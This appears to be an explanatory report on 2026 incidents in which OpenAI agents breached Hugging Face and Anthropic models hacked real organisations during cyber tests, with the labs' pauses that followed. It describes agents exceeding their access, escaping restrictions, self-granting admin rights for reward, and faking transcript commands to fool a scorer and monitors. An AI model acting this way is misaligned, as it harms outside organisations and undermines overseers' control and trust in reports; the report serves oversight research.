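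Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after the attack began. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted law enforcement. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) blames OpenAI's failure to act on earlier warning signs.

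Part of the attack stopped early on 12 July, when many of the agents shut down at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. Nobody has explained why they stopped. If they had kept running, the attack on Hugging Face might have been larger on its last day.

This wasn't loss of control in the full sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because people had a clear way to regain it. The agents needed OpenAI's computers to run, and OpenAI could shut them down. But for most of the time, the people who could have shut them down didn't understand what the agents were doing.

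Agents developed a technique that made a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found signs of it in about 7% of transcripts, and every instance was a small and obvious test. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR found very little interest in deceiving people. But people also rely on those transcripts, so a more successful version could mislead them too, whatever the agents intended.

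### Who investigated

METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope and could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. As Fortune (2026) noted, the review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

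The investigators could read only a fraction of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often described the agents too charitably. METR saw no sign that it lied but couldn't rule this out. An agent's written reasoning may also not show what caused its actions, which further weakens the evidence about motives.

Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI corrected its first account of the incident, adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. But according to OpenAI's technical report, a different unreleased model from Astra's family regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

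### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic checked its own cyber tests in response to the news from OpenAI. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

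| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of several hundred rows | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
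| An unreleased research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 needed the longest plan. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, and it at first thought it needed a phone number to get an email address. It failed to find a free number or get money to buy one, then found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then mistakenly decided that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

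Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal of its own. All three were doing the assigned task, mostly under a false belief about where they were. That explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

The attacks were limited, but people were slow to discover them. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed the attacks.

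### How often this happens

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Companies rarely report uneventful runs as well as bad ones, as Anthropic did here. The rate doesn't measure how likely a model would be to attack a real system if it found one, because most runs may never have presented that opportunity.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded a much higher rate in its own cyber testing. About 8% of runs (10 of 122) included at least one unsanctioned action, with 19 such actions in total. The two rates don't show which set of models was safer, because the tests were different and an unsanctioned action can be far less serious than breaking into a company. Dubach notes that OpenAI treats the institute's incident as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

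In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the message board. A low rate is less reassuring when one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began took part in it.

Most other cases have no such count. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to keep systematic records and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the findings.

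### Security failures or early signs of lost control

One reading is that these were ordinary security failures in which the intruder was an AI model. The companies asked models to hack, removed safeguards, and failed to seal the test environments. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure to align the model with people's intentions.

OpenAI's later tests provide some support for this. With the normal ChatGPT harness and instructions, models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it improved those monitors by studying this incident, so they may do less well against a different one.

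Poor security allowed the agents to get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI's training records provide the strongest evidence that the hacking assignment wasn't the only cause, because they show agents trying to get around restrictions during tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through the limits on its internet access. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, much as models in laboratory studies learned to cheat when cheating earned rewards.

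CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the Hugging Face breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI also calls the breach a "warning shot" for loss of control.

For a few days, the agents in the Hugging Face case seem to have had all three of Bengio and colleagues' factors: capability, propensity and opportunity. They had no lasting goal beyond the test and, as far as the investigators could tell, little tendency to hide from people. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence because the models mostly acted on incorrect information about their surroundings, although Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

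The incidents don't show that more capable models are always harder to control. In Anthropic's cases the newest model behaved best, although three cases outside a controlled experiment can't establish a trend. OpenAI's research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its training favoured persistence and teamwork, so what developers reward may matter as much as a model's capability.

### Pauses and a shelved release

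For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It also began monitoring the written reasoning of its most capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should otherwise stop the activity.

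Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a narrower pause, lasting several weeks, in the riskier reinforcement learning environments.

Despite OpenAI's new controls, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report that month. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional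 safeguards.

Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This time the company found the problem before release, though it had already learned from Hugging Face that a model can do damage during testing.
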